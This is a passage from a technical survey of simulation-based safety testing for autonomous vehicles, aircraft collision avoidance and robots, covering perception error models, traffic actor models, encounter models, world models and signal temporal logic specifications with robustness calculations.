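2. Match each reported object to a true object at most 10 m away. A true object with no match is a miss, and a report with no match is a false detection.
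3. Sort the true objects by distance (in bands of 10 m), direction (in sectors of 30°) and how much of the object is visible (in four levels).
4. For each group, estimate how often a detected object is missed in the next frame, how often a missed object stays missed, and how large the position errors are.

This gives seven numbers per group, two for detection and five for a Gaussian distribution of errors in distance and angle. Some groups contain few or no objects, so the team smoothed each group's values towards those of its neighbours.

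The matching distance affects the result. With a limit of 10 m, a report 9 m from the true car counts as a detection with a large position error, but with a limit of 5 m it would count as a miss plus a false detection.

This model alters only objects that exist, so it never produces false detections. To add them, a tester could count the unmatched reports in each distance band and insert new ones at the same rate. EMPERROR generates false detections with a neural network that processes the whole scene at once, so it can report the same car twice at different distances or give a row of parked cars similar errors in orientation. Real camera-based detectors make both kinds of mistake, and a model that treats each object separately cannot reproduce them.

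Piazzoni and colleagues then used their models to compare sensors, with 500 simulated runs per test. In one test, a pedestrian stepped in front of the car. The car came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera-only model and in none with the lidar model. Comparing detection rates would have missed this difference, because the two models detected the pedestrian at similar rates. The camera model's position errors, however, were so large that the car did not recognise the coming collision.

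The hardest part is checking the error model. The model is valid if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system, and Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that showing this properly would require physical tests. Hanselmann and colleagues made a partial check on recorded data. When they gave a planner the real output of a camera-based detector, the planner's three-second plans led to a collision in 3.40% of scenes, compared with 3.56% when they used EMPERROR's most likely output for the same scenes. But when they searched for harmful errors that were still plausible under the model, the collision rate rose by as much as 85%, from 3.36% to 6.20%, for one of the three detectors they modelled. The planner can therefore perform normally on typical errors and still be vulnerable to unusual combinations of them.

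*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses fixed error rates and lists this as a limitation, since real error rates may vary with weather, traffic and light.

### When misses repeat

Perception errors can persist, like those of an altimeter that sticks. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) used independent errors in most of its robot manipulation tests, but warns that real errors depend on viewpoint, occlusion and the object's pose. These conditions change slowly, so a detector that misses an object in one frame is likely to miss it in the next.

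Suppose a detector misses a car in 5% of frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of missing it in ten particular frames in a row is 0.05<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 10 trillion. Now suppose that after one miss, the chance of another is 80%. For the overall miss rate to stay at 5%, the chance of a miss straight after a detection must be about 1.05%. The chance of ten misses in a row becomes

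0.05 × 0.8<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.0067,

or about 1 in 149. This is roughly 70 billion times higher, although the detector's average miss rate has not changed.

| Misses in a row | Independent frames | 80% chance that a miss repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 31 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 149 |
| 14 | 1 in 1.6 quintillion | 1 in 364 |

At ten frames per second, a car that stays in view would be missed at least ten times in a row about every 75 seconds. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a run that long would happen about once in 34,000 years.

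The last row of the table corresponds to a case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, drops an object after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A tester who assumed that misses were independent from frame to frame would conclude that this practically never happens.

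Whether errors repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) contrasts rain, which can disturb each measurement independently, with a car whose surface reflects badly and causes the same problem every time. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give a real example of a lidar detector losing a car for three frames, probably because the car was distant and black. A tracker that assumed independent misses at a rate of 5% would calculate an 11% probability that the car was still there, compared with 87.5% for one that allowed for repeated misses.

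False detections can persist too. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one that lasted 19 seconds, about 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 8 m/s. Motro and Ghosh found that persistent false detections were a bigger problem than persistent misses for a strong lidar detector. Allowing for the false detections raised its tracking score from 81.4 to 86.6, while allowing for the misses raised it only from 86.4 to 86.6. But such a score averages over all frames, and a single long run of misses at the wrong moment can cause a crash.

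Piazzoni and colleagues reproduce persistence with a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends only on the current conditions and on whether the previous frame was a miss. Their data has two frames per second, so a run of five misses lasts 2.5 seconds. If a tester used the same probabilities in a simulator running at ten frames per second, five misses in a row would last half a second.

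A Markov chain can still underestimate long runs of misses, because it gives an object missed twenty times in a row the same chance of being detected next as an object missed once. In the extreme case, the detector always misses one particular car in every twenty and always detects the others. The average miss rate is again 5%, but the chance that a car is missed ten times in a row is 1 in 20.

### The same software on real and simulated signals

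To check a signal-level simulator, researchers can run the same perception software on a real recording and on a simulated copy of it. Lim, Jeon and colleagues did this in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), using recordings from five cameras on a car in two South Korean districts. They rebuilt the drives in a digital twin, then used an image generator to make the simulator's pictures look real. Three detectors trained on real images processed the original recordings, the simulator's pictures and the generator's versions of those pictures. The table gives the detectors' mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and lower when it makes false detections.

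| Images | FCOS3D | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 52.2 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| Simulator | 24.8 | 30.8 | 31.1 |
| Simulator, made photorealistic | 32.0 | 37.0 | 35.5 |

Lim and colleagues also measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is zero if they match. The image generator reduced this distance by 87%, from 101.3 to 12.7, but closed only 15 to 27% of the gap in detection scores.

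Part of the remaining gap is due to vehicle geometry rather than appearance. The simulator had a limited library of vehicles, and their corners were on average 0.57 m from those of the real ones. The detectors scored lower because of these differences even if they located the simulated vehicles correctly.

Realism scores measure whole images or sets of images, but a driving decision may depend on the few pixels that show a distant pedestrian. An image generator can also change what an object appears to be while keeping the picture convincing. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* reports the same problem with lidar, where simulated point clouds could score as well as real data on realism just by matching the density of points in each part of the scene, without modelling any objects.

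Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that a simulator can look less realistic and still be better for testing. On one set of recordings, UniSim had a smaller lidar error than SaLF and scored better on a measure of how similar two images look to people. The team also ran a complete driving system on 187 real highway sequences and their simulated copies. The system's detections on SaLF's data matched those on real data more closely (0.78 out of 1, against 0.74 for UniSim). The end points of its five-second plans were also closer to those planned on real data, differing by 0.83 with SaLF and 0.99 with UniSim (presumably metres). The two comparisons used different recordings, so they do not prove that the ranking reversed.

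Perception errors do not always change the plan. Cao and colleagues found that neural rendering made a driving model worse at mapping its surroundings but did not appear to remove the information it needed for planning. *RealEngine* (2025) reports that planning scores on real and simulated sensor data differed by only about 1%. Both tests were open-loop. Similar averages can also hide different failures. If the simulated images cause five new crashes in a thousand scenes and prevent five others, the crash rate stays the same.

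*Cam2Sim* (2026) let a camera-based driving model control the car, with three runs in each setting. The model completed the route every time on a real road and in a Gaussian-splatting copy of it. In ordinary CARLA graphics, it left the road or crashed every time before completing a quarter of the route. Even in the realistic copy, the car was outside the permitted corridor around the real car's path 67% of the time.

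## Simulating the world and the other actors in it

The environment needs physics to determine how things move, and a distribution of starting situations from which the simulator draws the first state of each rollout. It also needs behaviour for the other people and machines in the scene, called *actors*.

In the two-aircraft example, the physics is a few additions and the intruder closes at constant speed. A fuller aircraft simulator, in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), includes pilots as well. One model generates the manoeuvres a pilot would make anyway, and another determines how the pilot responds to an advisory. The pilot belongs to the environment because the part under test is the software that gives the advice. NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator AlpaSim runs the driving policy, rendering, traffic, controller and physics as separate programs, so a team can replace the traffic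 and keep everything else. (For a language-model agent, the actors are simulated users and the world is a set of software tools.)

Wrong physics alone can change a test's result. A car braking from 20 m/s needs about 29 m to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.7, as on a dry road, but 51 m if it is 0.4, as it may be on a wet one. The problem is harder for robots that handle objects, because small contact forces determine whether a cup slips. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) list friction and contact physics among the causes of the gap between simulated and real results in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*.

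### Hand-written scenarios

An engineer can write a scenario by hand, such as "the car ahead brakes suddenly", and leave some quantities open. These *parameters* might be the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, and when and how hard the car ahead brakes. The simulator takes their values from a grid or draws them at random. A grid with ten values for each of these five parameters requires 100,000 rollouts.

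*RealEngine* includes hand-designed tests at three levels of difficulty for each scene, with hazards such as a stationary car blocking the lane. Aircraft testers also design encounters for particular purposes. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes a set of encounters in which one aircraft hovers while another loiters, passes, lands or takes off.

The parameter values can come from traffic measurements or from the engineer's judgement. In real traffic the parameters depend on one another, so drawing each one separately can produce unrealistic combinations. For example, it can put a car 5 m behind another at 30 m/s, a gap of a sixth of a second, where even a very good policy may crash. The share of points that fail on a grid of parameter values is not a failure rate, because the points have no probabilities attached. Someone also has to think of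 each situation before it can be tested.

### Replaying recorded traffic

In *log replay*, the simulator replays a recorded drive with the policy controlling one car and everything else moving exactly as it did in the recording. Testers don't have to invent the situation, and the traffic is realistic for as long as the tested car behaves like the recorded one.

Suppose two recorded cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one 25 m behind the other. At 2 seconds the driver in front brakes at 5 m/s². The driver behind reacts one second later, brakes equally hard and stops 5 m behind the front car. A tester then replays the recording in simulation with a policy driving the front car. The policy brakes at 1 second, perhaps because it detected a pedestrian sooner, but the replayed car behind still brakes at 3 seconds.

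| Time | Tested car's speed | Replayed car's speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 25 m |
| 2 s | 15 m/s | 20 m/s | 22.5 m |
| 3 s | 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 15 m |
| 4 s | 5 m/s | 15 m/s | 5 m |
| 4.5 s | 2.5 m/s | 12.5 m/s | 0 m |

The replayed car hits the tested car at a closing speed of 10 m/s. A real driver would have seen the brake lights a second earlier and could again have stopped 5 m short. Braking 0.3 seconds sooner than the recorded driver is enough to cause a collision, so a more cautious policy gets a worse result. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed actors seem far more aggressive than real road users because they cannot leave their recorded paths.

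Replay can also hide failures. *SimNet* (2021) tested one driving planner with replayed traffic and then with learned actors that react. Rear collisions fell from 60 to 2, but cases in which the car was too passive rose from 32 to 124. The planner had learned to start moving when the car behind it did. In replay, the car behind always moved at the recorded moment, which gave the planner its cue. A car that reacts waits for the car in front to move, so the planner never got that cue.

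A common remedy is to count only the collisions that the tested car caused. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports both total and at-fault collisions for driving policies in replayed traffic, and the choice of count can affect which policy looks better. A policy trained only by driving among copies of itself collided in 2.7% of scenarios and was at fault in 2.1%. An imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving collided in 4.4% but was at fault in only 1.6%. The difference in at-fault collisions is about as large as the reported uncertainty. Assigning fault removes the false alarms but does not show what would have happened next if the other driver had braked.

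### Actors that follow rules

To make the other cars react, a simulator can calculate their movements from a rule. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its own speed *v*, the gap *s* to the car ahead, and the speed Δ*v* at which it is catching up:

acceleration = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>4</sup> − (*s*<sub>des</sub>/*s*)<sup>2</sup>]

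*s*<sub>des</sub> = *s*<sub>0</sub> + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

Here *v*<sub>0</sub> is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, *s*<sub>des</sub> the desired gap, *s*<sub>0</sub> the smallest acceptable gap, *T* the preferred time gap, *a* the maximum acceleration and *b* a comfortable braking rate. With *v*<sub>0</sub> = 30 m/s, *s*<sub>0</sub> = 2 m, *T* = 1 s, *a* = 1 m/s² and *b* = 2 m/s², the desired gap at 20 m/s behind a car travelling at the same speed is 22 m. If the car ahead is 5 m/s slower, the desired gap rises to 57 m, and a driver 25 m behind it brakes at about 4.5 m/s².

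A tester can draw these constants at random to get impatient and relaxed drivers. But the basic rule doesn't model reaction time or lapses of attention, and Montali and colleagues consider such actors too accommodating. A policy that cuts in sharply may pass the test because every simulated driver makes room for it at once. IDM also controls only speed along a lane, so lane changes need another rule. The driving benchmark nuPlan uses IDM for cars, but its pedestrians and cyclists do not react, because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024).

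Reactive traffic can make a test harder. *REINS* (2026) switched recorded highway cars within 50 m of the tested car from replay to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) once they began to interact with it. One planner's collision rate rose from 6.12% to 6.94%, and another's from 12.78% to 15.36%. One possible reason is that an IDM car also departs from the recording and may close a gap that the real driver left open.

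### Actors learned from recordings

Researchers can also train a neural network on recorded traffic to predict each actor's next movement from the map and everyone's recent positions. The simulator draws one of the likely movements for each actor, updates the scene and runs the network again. The main public source of training data, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, has about 487,000 nine-second training scenarios. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces nuPlan's IDM cars with learned actors.

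Many of these networks work like language models, but choose the next short piece of movement instead of the next word. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) note in *RLFTSim* that their half-second pieces may make the actors slow to respond. A car moving at 20 m/s covers 10 m in half a second.

Small errors also build up, since each prediction starts from the result of the last. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, found that after eight seconds their simulated actors were off the road 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as the recorded ones. Their system, CNeVA, lets a tester ask for particular driving styles, but when the team steered an early version towards lower speeds, 76% of the actors stalled.

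The recordings show how people reacted to the original car, which may have driven quite differently from the car under test. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) made the tested car depart from its recorded path. Learned actors collided with it far less often than replayed ones did, but still much more often than when it kept to that path.

Self-play trains actors with little or no human data by letting copies of one policy learn to drive among each other. The copies may settle on habits that people do not share. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, the policy trained purely by self-play collided in 1.0% of scenarios among copies of itself, but caused collisions in 2.1% among replayed humans. Adding half an hour of human driving to its training cut the at-fault rate to 0.7%.

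### Measuring how realistic the actors are

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the best-known test of simulated traffic. An entrant's program receives about one second of recorded traffic, with up to 128 actors, and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The score measures how probable the real continuation was, as estimated from those 32 simulations.

To score speed, for example, the scoring program sorts the simulated speeds into bands and finds the band that contains the recorded speed. If a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in that band, the recorded speed has a likelihood of 0.25. The program takes the geometric mean of these likelihoods over time, then combines the results for different measures. The original nine measures covered speed and acceleration, distances and collisions between actors, and position on the road. The 2025 version adds red-light violations, according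 to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page.

Even a perfect copy of the real future cannot score 1, because the metric does not depend on the order of events. If a car speeds up from 0 to 10 m/s, its speeds fall into several bands, so no single band has a likelihood of 1. The following scores come from Lu and colleagues.

| Actors | Motion | Interaction | Map | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their last speed and heading | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 | 0.3985 |
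| CNeVA | 0.4732 | 0.7482 | 0.8091 | 0.7145 |
| SMART-R1, the best listed | 0.4940 | 0.8109 | 0.9194 | 0.7855 |
| Copy the real future | 0.5565 | 0.8576 | 0.9593 | 0.8330 |

The last row comes from a 2024 paper and may use an older version of the metric. Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for RLFTSim, with three rival systems less than 0.003 behind. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator, on the 2024 version of the metric. Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026, but its *Challenges* page lists the leaderboards as still open.

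Scores this close together may mean that the actors are nearly as good as they can be, or that the metric is no longer sensitive enough to separate them. Ahmadi and colleagues suspect the metric is part of the reason. Its average also depends mostly on ordinary driving, because the dataset contains few crashes or near-crashes. Several entrants in 2023 searched for simulated futures without collisions or discarded those that had them. Montali and colleagues point out that some drivers are distracted, and that a poor policy ought to crash sometimes. Discarding collisions can even remove those that the tested car caused.

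The challenge also lets entrants control the tested car, so it does not measure how their actors respond to somebody else's policy. In *ReactSim-Bench*, the model MTR reproduced recorded movements less accurately than another model, CTG, but had fewer collisions with a tested car that left its recorded path. A tester who chooses actors by their realism score may therefore not get the ones that react best.

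### Encounter models for aircraft

Aircraft testers usually generate new encounters from a statistical model fitted to radar data. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Search the radar tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close, and extract variables such as their airspeeds, the angle of approach and the distance at which they passed.
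2. Fit a *Bayesian network* to the starting states. This is a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each.
3. Fit a second network that gives the probability of each climb rate and turn rate from the values one time step earlier.
4. Draw a starting state from the first network, then run the second forward to produce the flight paths.

Because the tables record dependencies, the model can link airspeed to altitude and avoid many of the implausible combinations that come from drawing each value separately. A widely used model from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory uses nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. It includes how air traffic control coordinates two aircraft's movements. Other models cover aircraft that may not be in contact with controllers, as well as gliders and balloons.

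The recorded aircraft may already have been following advisories from a collision-avoidance system. If the model includes those manoeuvres, the simulated aircraft start to avoid each other before the system under test acts. A European model, based on more than 12 million flight hours, therefore removes the effect of advisories wherever the radar data include them.

The model's structure also limits which encounters it can produce. A 2006 model allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre in each dimension, so it could not generate an intruder that levelled off and then resumed its climb. Lincoln Laboratory's later model allows several manoeuvres.

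Pilot behaviour needs its own model. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, criticise models in which pilots respond the same way regardless of the encounter or how the system has been alerting them. Such models can underestimate collision risk. In the earlier four-second example, a pilot response one second late turned a pass into a collision.

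Radar data also cannot describe aircraft that hardly anyone flies yet, and the 2025 review warns that there may be too little data to model new types accurately. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) notes a different problem, that encounters designed to trigger last-moment avoidance may be the wrong test for a drone system that is meant to keep its distance from the start.

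### World models that generate the next observation

A *learned world model* is a neural network, trained on video, that takes recent observations and the agent's action and generates the next observation, usually as camera images. It replaces the simulator's physics, actors and rendering. Runs can differ because the network samples its output at random.

In February, Waymo (2026) announced such a model, built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. It produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control it by specifying the car's driving actions, by setting the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or by giving written instructions. It can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

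Because Genie 3 learned from a very large video collection, Waymo's model can generate situations that its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road. Waymo says the model also stays realistic when the simulated car takes a very different route from the recorded one, where reconstructed scenes break down. The announcement gives no figures on how closely the simulated results match real ones.

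In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict, from a two-armed robot's planned movements, what its four cameras would show. They tested eight policies on five tasks in the simulation, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The predicted success rates ranked the policies well but were lower than the real ones.

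The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects and coloured backgrounds to the scenes, then made the same changes in the real world. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that having to handle a new object would hurt performance the most and that extra soft toys on the table would hurt it the least. The videos also showed why the policy failed. For example, when the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

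In another test, the simulated robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it, and in a third it touched a person's hand while grabbing a block. The team reproduced both failures with real props. Such situations are hard to test safely on hardware, so a simulator that finds these failures is useful even if its success rates are wrong.

Choromanski and colleagues report that the simulator models contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. An error like this can make a good policy fail, or let a bad one succeed by giving it an object to pick up. The episodes last only eight seconds, and keeping four camera views consistent for a minute or more is still an unsolved problem.

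Most simulators track the position of every object, so a program can calculate whether the gripper touched the hand. This world model outputs only images, so people had to watch and judge each video. Badithela and colleagues warn that video models hallucinate and often get real-world dynamics wrong. To correct for the simulator's bias, they use a small number of real trials paired with simulated ones.

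### How the starting situations determine a failure probability

A failure probability is an average over starting situations, so it depends on how often each one occurs:

*P*(failure) = Σ *P*(situation) × *P*(failure | situation)

Suppose a collision-avoidance policy fails in 1 in 10,000 encounters with a level intruder and in 1 in 100 with an intruder that is climbing or descending. If 5% of intruders climb or descend, the policy's overall failure probability is about 6 in 10,000. If 30% do, the same policy's failure probability is about 31 in 10,000.

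Policy B fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters of either kind, so its rate is 10 in 10,000 whatever the mix. Policy A is therefore safer in the first airspace and B in the second. Two teams simulating different airspaces could disagree about which policy to install, even if each ran a million perfect simulations.

The unit of a failure rate also matters. Encounter models generate only close encounters, so their results are probabilities per encounter. If an aircraft has one such encounter every 1,000 flight hours, 6 failures in 10,000 encounters means 6 in 10 million flight hours. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests on Waymo's dataset, the best policies caused a collision in about 0.6% of the nine-second scenarios, which would be a crash about every 25 minutes of continuous driving. But the dataset consists of segments selected from longer recordings, so that rate may not apply to everyday driving.

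Replay cannot produce situations that are missing from the data, and models fitted to the data usually give them a probability close to zero. A hazard that occurs once in a million miles has a 90% chance of being absent from 100,000 miles of recordings. If it is absent, replaying those recordings for a billion miles will not produce it.

Simplifications can remove situations that the data contained. The Sim Agents Challenge leaves out anything that enters the scene after the simulation begins, so a child never runs out from behind a parked van. In such a test, a policy gains no advantage by slowing down near parked vans instead of speeding past them.

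Engineers can add missing situations by hand or generate them with a world model. Neither method shows how often those situations happen, and if nobody has recorded a situation, testers have little to check the simulated behaviour against. They can report these results separately, as a list of situations that the policy handled or failed to handle. To include them in a failure probability, they need a frequency from another source, such as accident records. If a tester puts an elephant into one drive in every hundred, the resulting failure probability applies only to a city where elephants appear that often.

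## How a specification turns a trajectory into a verdict

To test a requirement such as "the aircraft must stay well clear of each other", an engineer has to turn it into a calculation on a trajectory by choosing which quantities to measure, which values are acceptable and over what period. The calculation should use the true states in the record, not the agent's observations. Otherwise, if a sensor overestimates the distance between two aircraft, a collision could be counted as a pass.

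An exact requirement is usually easier to write for a whole system than for one learned part of it. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, therefore recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system. Their example is software that distinguishes people from other objects on the road. Nobody has a good mathematical definition of what such software should do, but a rule that the car must keep a minimum distance from every object while moving can be written using only positions and speeds.

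### Always, eventually and until

The most common language for these specifications is *signal temporal logic* (STL). A signal is a quantity that changes over time, such as the distance between two aircraft. The simplest formula compares a signal with a threshold at one moment. Engineers join such comparisons with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and add three operators for time:

- "always" (□) means that a condition holds at every moment of an interval;
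- "eventually" (◇) means that it holds at one moment of the interval or more;
- "until" (U) means that one condition holds up to a moment in the interval when a second condition is true.

Corso and colleagues give two examples. The first requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds:

◇<sub>[0,100]</sub> (*d*<sub>goal</sub> < 10)

The second says that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time, an event known as a near mid-air collision:

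□<sub>[0,∞]</sub> ¬(*d*<sub>h</sub> < 500 ∧ *d*<sub>v</sub> < 100)

The "and" is essential. With "or" in its place, two aircraft at the same altitude and ten miles apart would violate the rule.

"Until" is stricter than the English word. Suppose a car must wait at a pedestrian crossing until it is clear, and an engineer writes

(speed = 0) U<sub>[0,60]</sub> (crossing clear).

A car that correctly waits 61 seconds while a crowd crosses violates this formula, because the crossing must clear within 60 seconds. The definition in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also requires the car to still be stationary at the moment the crossing clears.

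One operator can contain another. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) mentions a robot that must stop completely within two seconds of someone engaging its emergency brake. In STL this is □(brake engaged → ◇<sub>[0,2]</sub> speed = 0), where the arrow means "if, then".

### Calculating robustness

A program can evaluate these formulas to true or false. It can also calculate the *robustness*, a number that shows by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. The calculation starts with the comparisons and works outwards:

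- for "*v* is at least *c*", the robustness is *v* − *c*, and for "*v* is at most *c*" it is *c* − *v*;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger;
- "always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

For the two aircraft, the comparisons give 500 − *d*<sub>h</sub> and 100 − *d*<sub>v</sub>. The "and" takes the smaller of these. The "not" reverses its sign, which gives the larger of *d*<sub>h</sub> − 500 and *d*<sub>v</sub> − 100. Finally, "always" takes the minimum over time:

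ρ = min<sub>t</sub> max(*d*<sub>h</sub> − 500, *d*<sub>v</sub> − 100)

The larger margin counts at each moment because either kind of separation is enough to keep the aircraft safe. Here is the calculation, in feet, for three time points, with a second version of the last one.

| Time point | *d*<sub>h</sub> | *d*<sub>v</sub> | *d*<sub>h</sub> − 500 | *d*<sub>v</sub> − 100 | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
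| 1 | 1,200 | 80 | 700 | −20 | 700 |
| 2 | 600 | 90 | 100 | −10 | 100 |
| 3 | 450 | 130 | −50 | 30 | 30 |
| 3, changed | 450 | 60 | −50 | −40 | −40 |

The original trajectory has a robustness of 30 and passes. With the last point changed, the robustness is −40 and the trajectory fails. At that point, the aircraft needed another 40 feet of vertical separation or another 50 feet of horizontal separation to pass.

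A trajectory with positive robustness always satisfies the formula, and one with negative robustness always violates it, as *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states in a theorem. A trajectory with a robustness of exactly zero can either satisfy or violate it. For example, two aircraft exactly 500 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically score zero, and they pass only because the formula uses "less than" instead of "at most".

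The score also depends on how often the simulator records the state. The smallest margin at the recorded points is 30 feet. If both separations changed at a steady rate between the second and third points, the margin fell to about 13 feet in that interval, because the aircraft lost horizontal separation faster than they gained vertical separation.

### What the score hides

Only the worst moment affects the score. The trajectory above would still score 30 if the aircraft had started 5,000 feet apart, and so would a flight that kept a margin of 30 feet for ten minutes. A violation of 40 feet scores −40 whether it lasts one second or sixty.

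The score for "eventually" depends only on the best moment in the trajectory. A vehicle that gets within 4 feet of its goal scores 6 whether it arrives after 20 seconds or after 99, even though at 99 seconds it has almost missed the deadline. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) distinguishes this margin in space from a margin in time, and proposes averaged operators that reflect both.

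Corso and colleagues warn that variables with larger values can dominate the score. In the example, the second point scores 100 because of its horizontal margin, and the third scores 30 because of its vertical margin. But two aircraft approaching head-on at 800 feet per second use up 100 feet in an eighth of a second, while the 30-foot margin lasts more than a second at a vertical rate of 25 feet per second. The second point is arguably more dangerous, despite its higher score.

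One remedy is to divide each margin by its threshold. The three points then score 1.4, 0.2 and 0.3, so the trajectory still passes, but its worst moment is now the second point. Corso and colleagues note that scaling variables this way requires knowing their range, which testers may not know in advance.

Some researchers replace the minimum with a sum or an average, so that more of the trajectory affects the score. But a plain average can give a failing trajectory a positive score. The failing trajectory's margins of 700, 100 and −40, for example, average 253. Any replacement must therefore still be positive for passes and negative for failures. The choice of score matters because search algorithms use robustness to steer towards failures. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) tested an additive score as well as the usual one,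 and found that for some specifications the guided search did no better than random testing.

### What a finite rollout can refute

A *safety property* holds if some bad event never happens, and a *liveness property* holds if some good event eventually does. One rollout can refute a safety property. If two aircraft come too close in the twelfth second, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

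An "eventually" requirement with no deadline is a liveness property, and no finite rollout can refute it. A vehicle that has not reached its goal after 1,000 seconds might still reach it later. Showing that it never will requires an argument about the system itself. For example, if a deterministic simulation returns exactly to an earlier state, including the agent's memory, it will repeat that loop forever.

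Adding a deadline makes the property testable, because reaching 100 seconds without arriving is a bad event that a rollout can show. But the rollout has to last that long. If it stops after 60 seconds and the vehicle has come no closer than 200 feet, the robustness so far is −190. It could still rise to 10 if the vehicle reached the goal exactly before the deadline. The result is therefore undecided, and a tester who counts it as a pass or a failure is adding a rule that the formula does not contain.

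The aircraft formula has the opposite limitation. It covers all future time, so a finite rollout can violate it but cannot fully satisfy it. A pass means only that the aircraft stayed far enough apart until the simulation ended.

### Graded and comparative measures

Testers often report other measures alongside the verdict, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles or the *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in 14 kinds of situation and analysed the minimum time to collision only for the 6 that the software passed. Used this way, the measure can distinguish a comfortable pass from a narrow one, and good results in one situation do not offset a crash in another.

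A graded measure is a poor substitute for the verdict, because trajectories with the same score can get different verdicts. A car travelling at 5 m/s towards a wall 10 m away has a time to collision of 2 seconds, and so does a car travelling at 30 m/s towards a wall 60 m away. If both brake at 5 m/s², the first stops in 2.5 m, but the second needs 90 m and hits the wall.

Comparative measures rank two trajectories without deciding whether either is acceptable. They are useful when every available option breaks some rule.

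### Formulas that do not match the intention

A checking program cannot detect an engineer's misunderstanding of a formula. It applies the formula as written, as *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out in a study of how people misread temporal logic.

People often misjudge what a formal specification allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a formula in signal temporal logic (STL) guaranteed that a team would win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that it did, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans that lose. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. When the formula allowed a loss, they were wrong more than half the time. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

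In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this in a study of 55 people. Some participants had to construct example trajectories before answering, and some of those also got feedback on whether their examples satisfied the formula. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between these groups and one that answered without constructing examples. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, because this study allowed only two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50%.

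Software that shows what a formula allows may still help people write formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a debugger that generates example signals for a formula so that its writer can spot unintended ones. The researchers, who had backgrounds in logic, found it useful for their own formulas. Language models can also translate written requirements into temporal logic, but *ReasonSTL* (2026) notes that most research on such translation has left out physical units and numerical thresholds, which supply the 500 and the 100 in the aircraft example.

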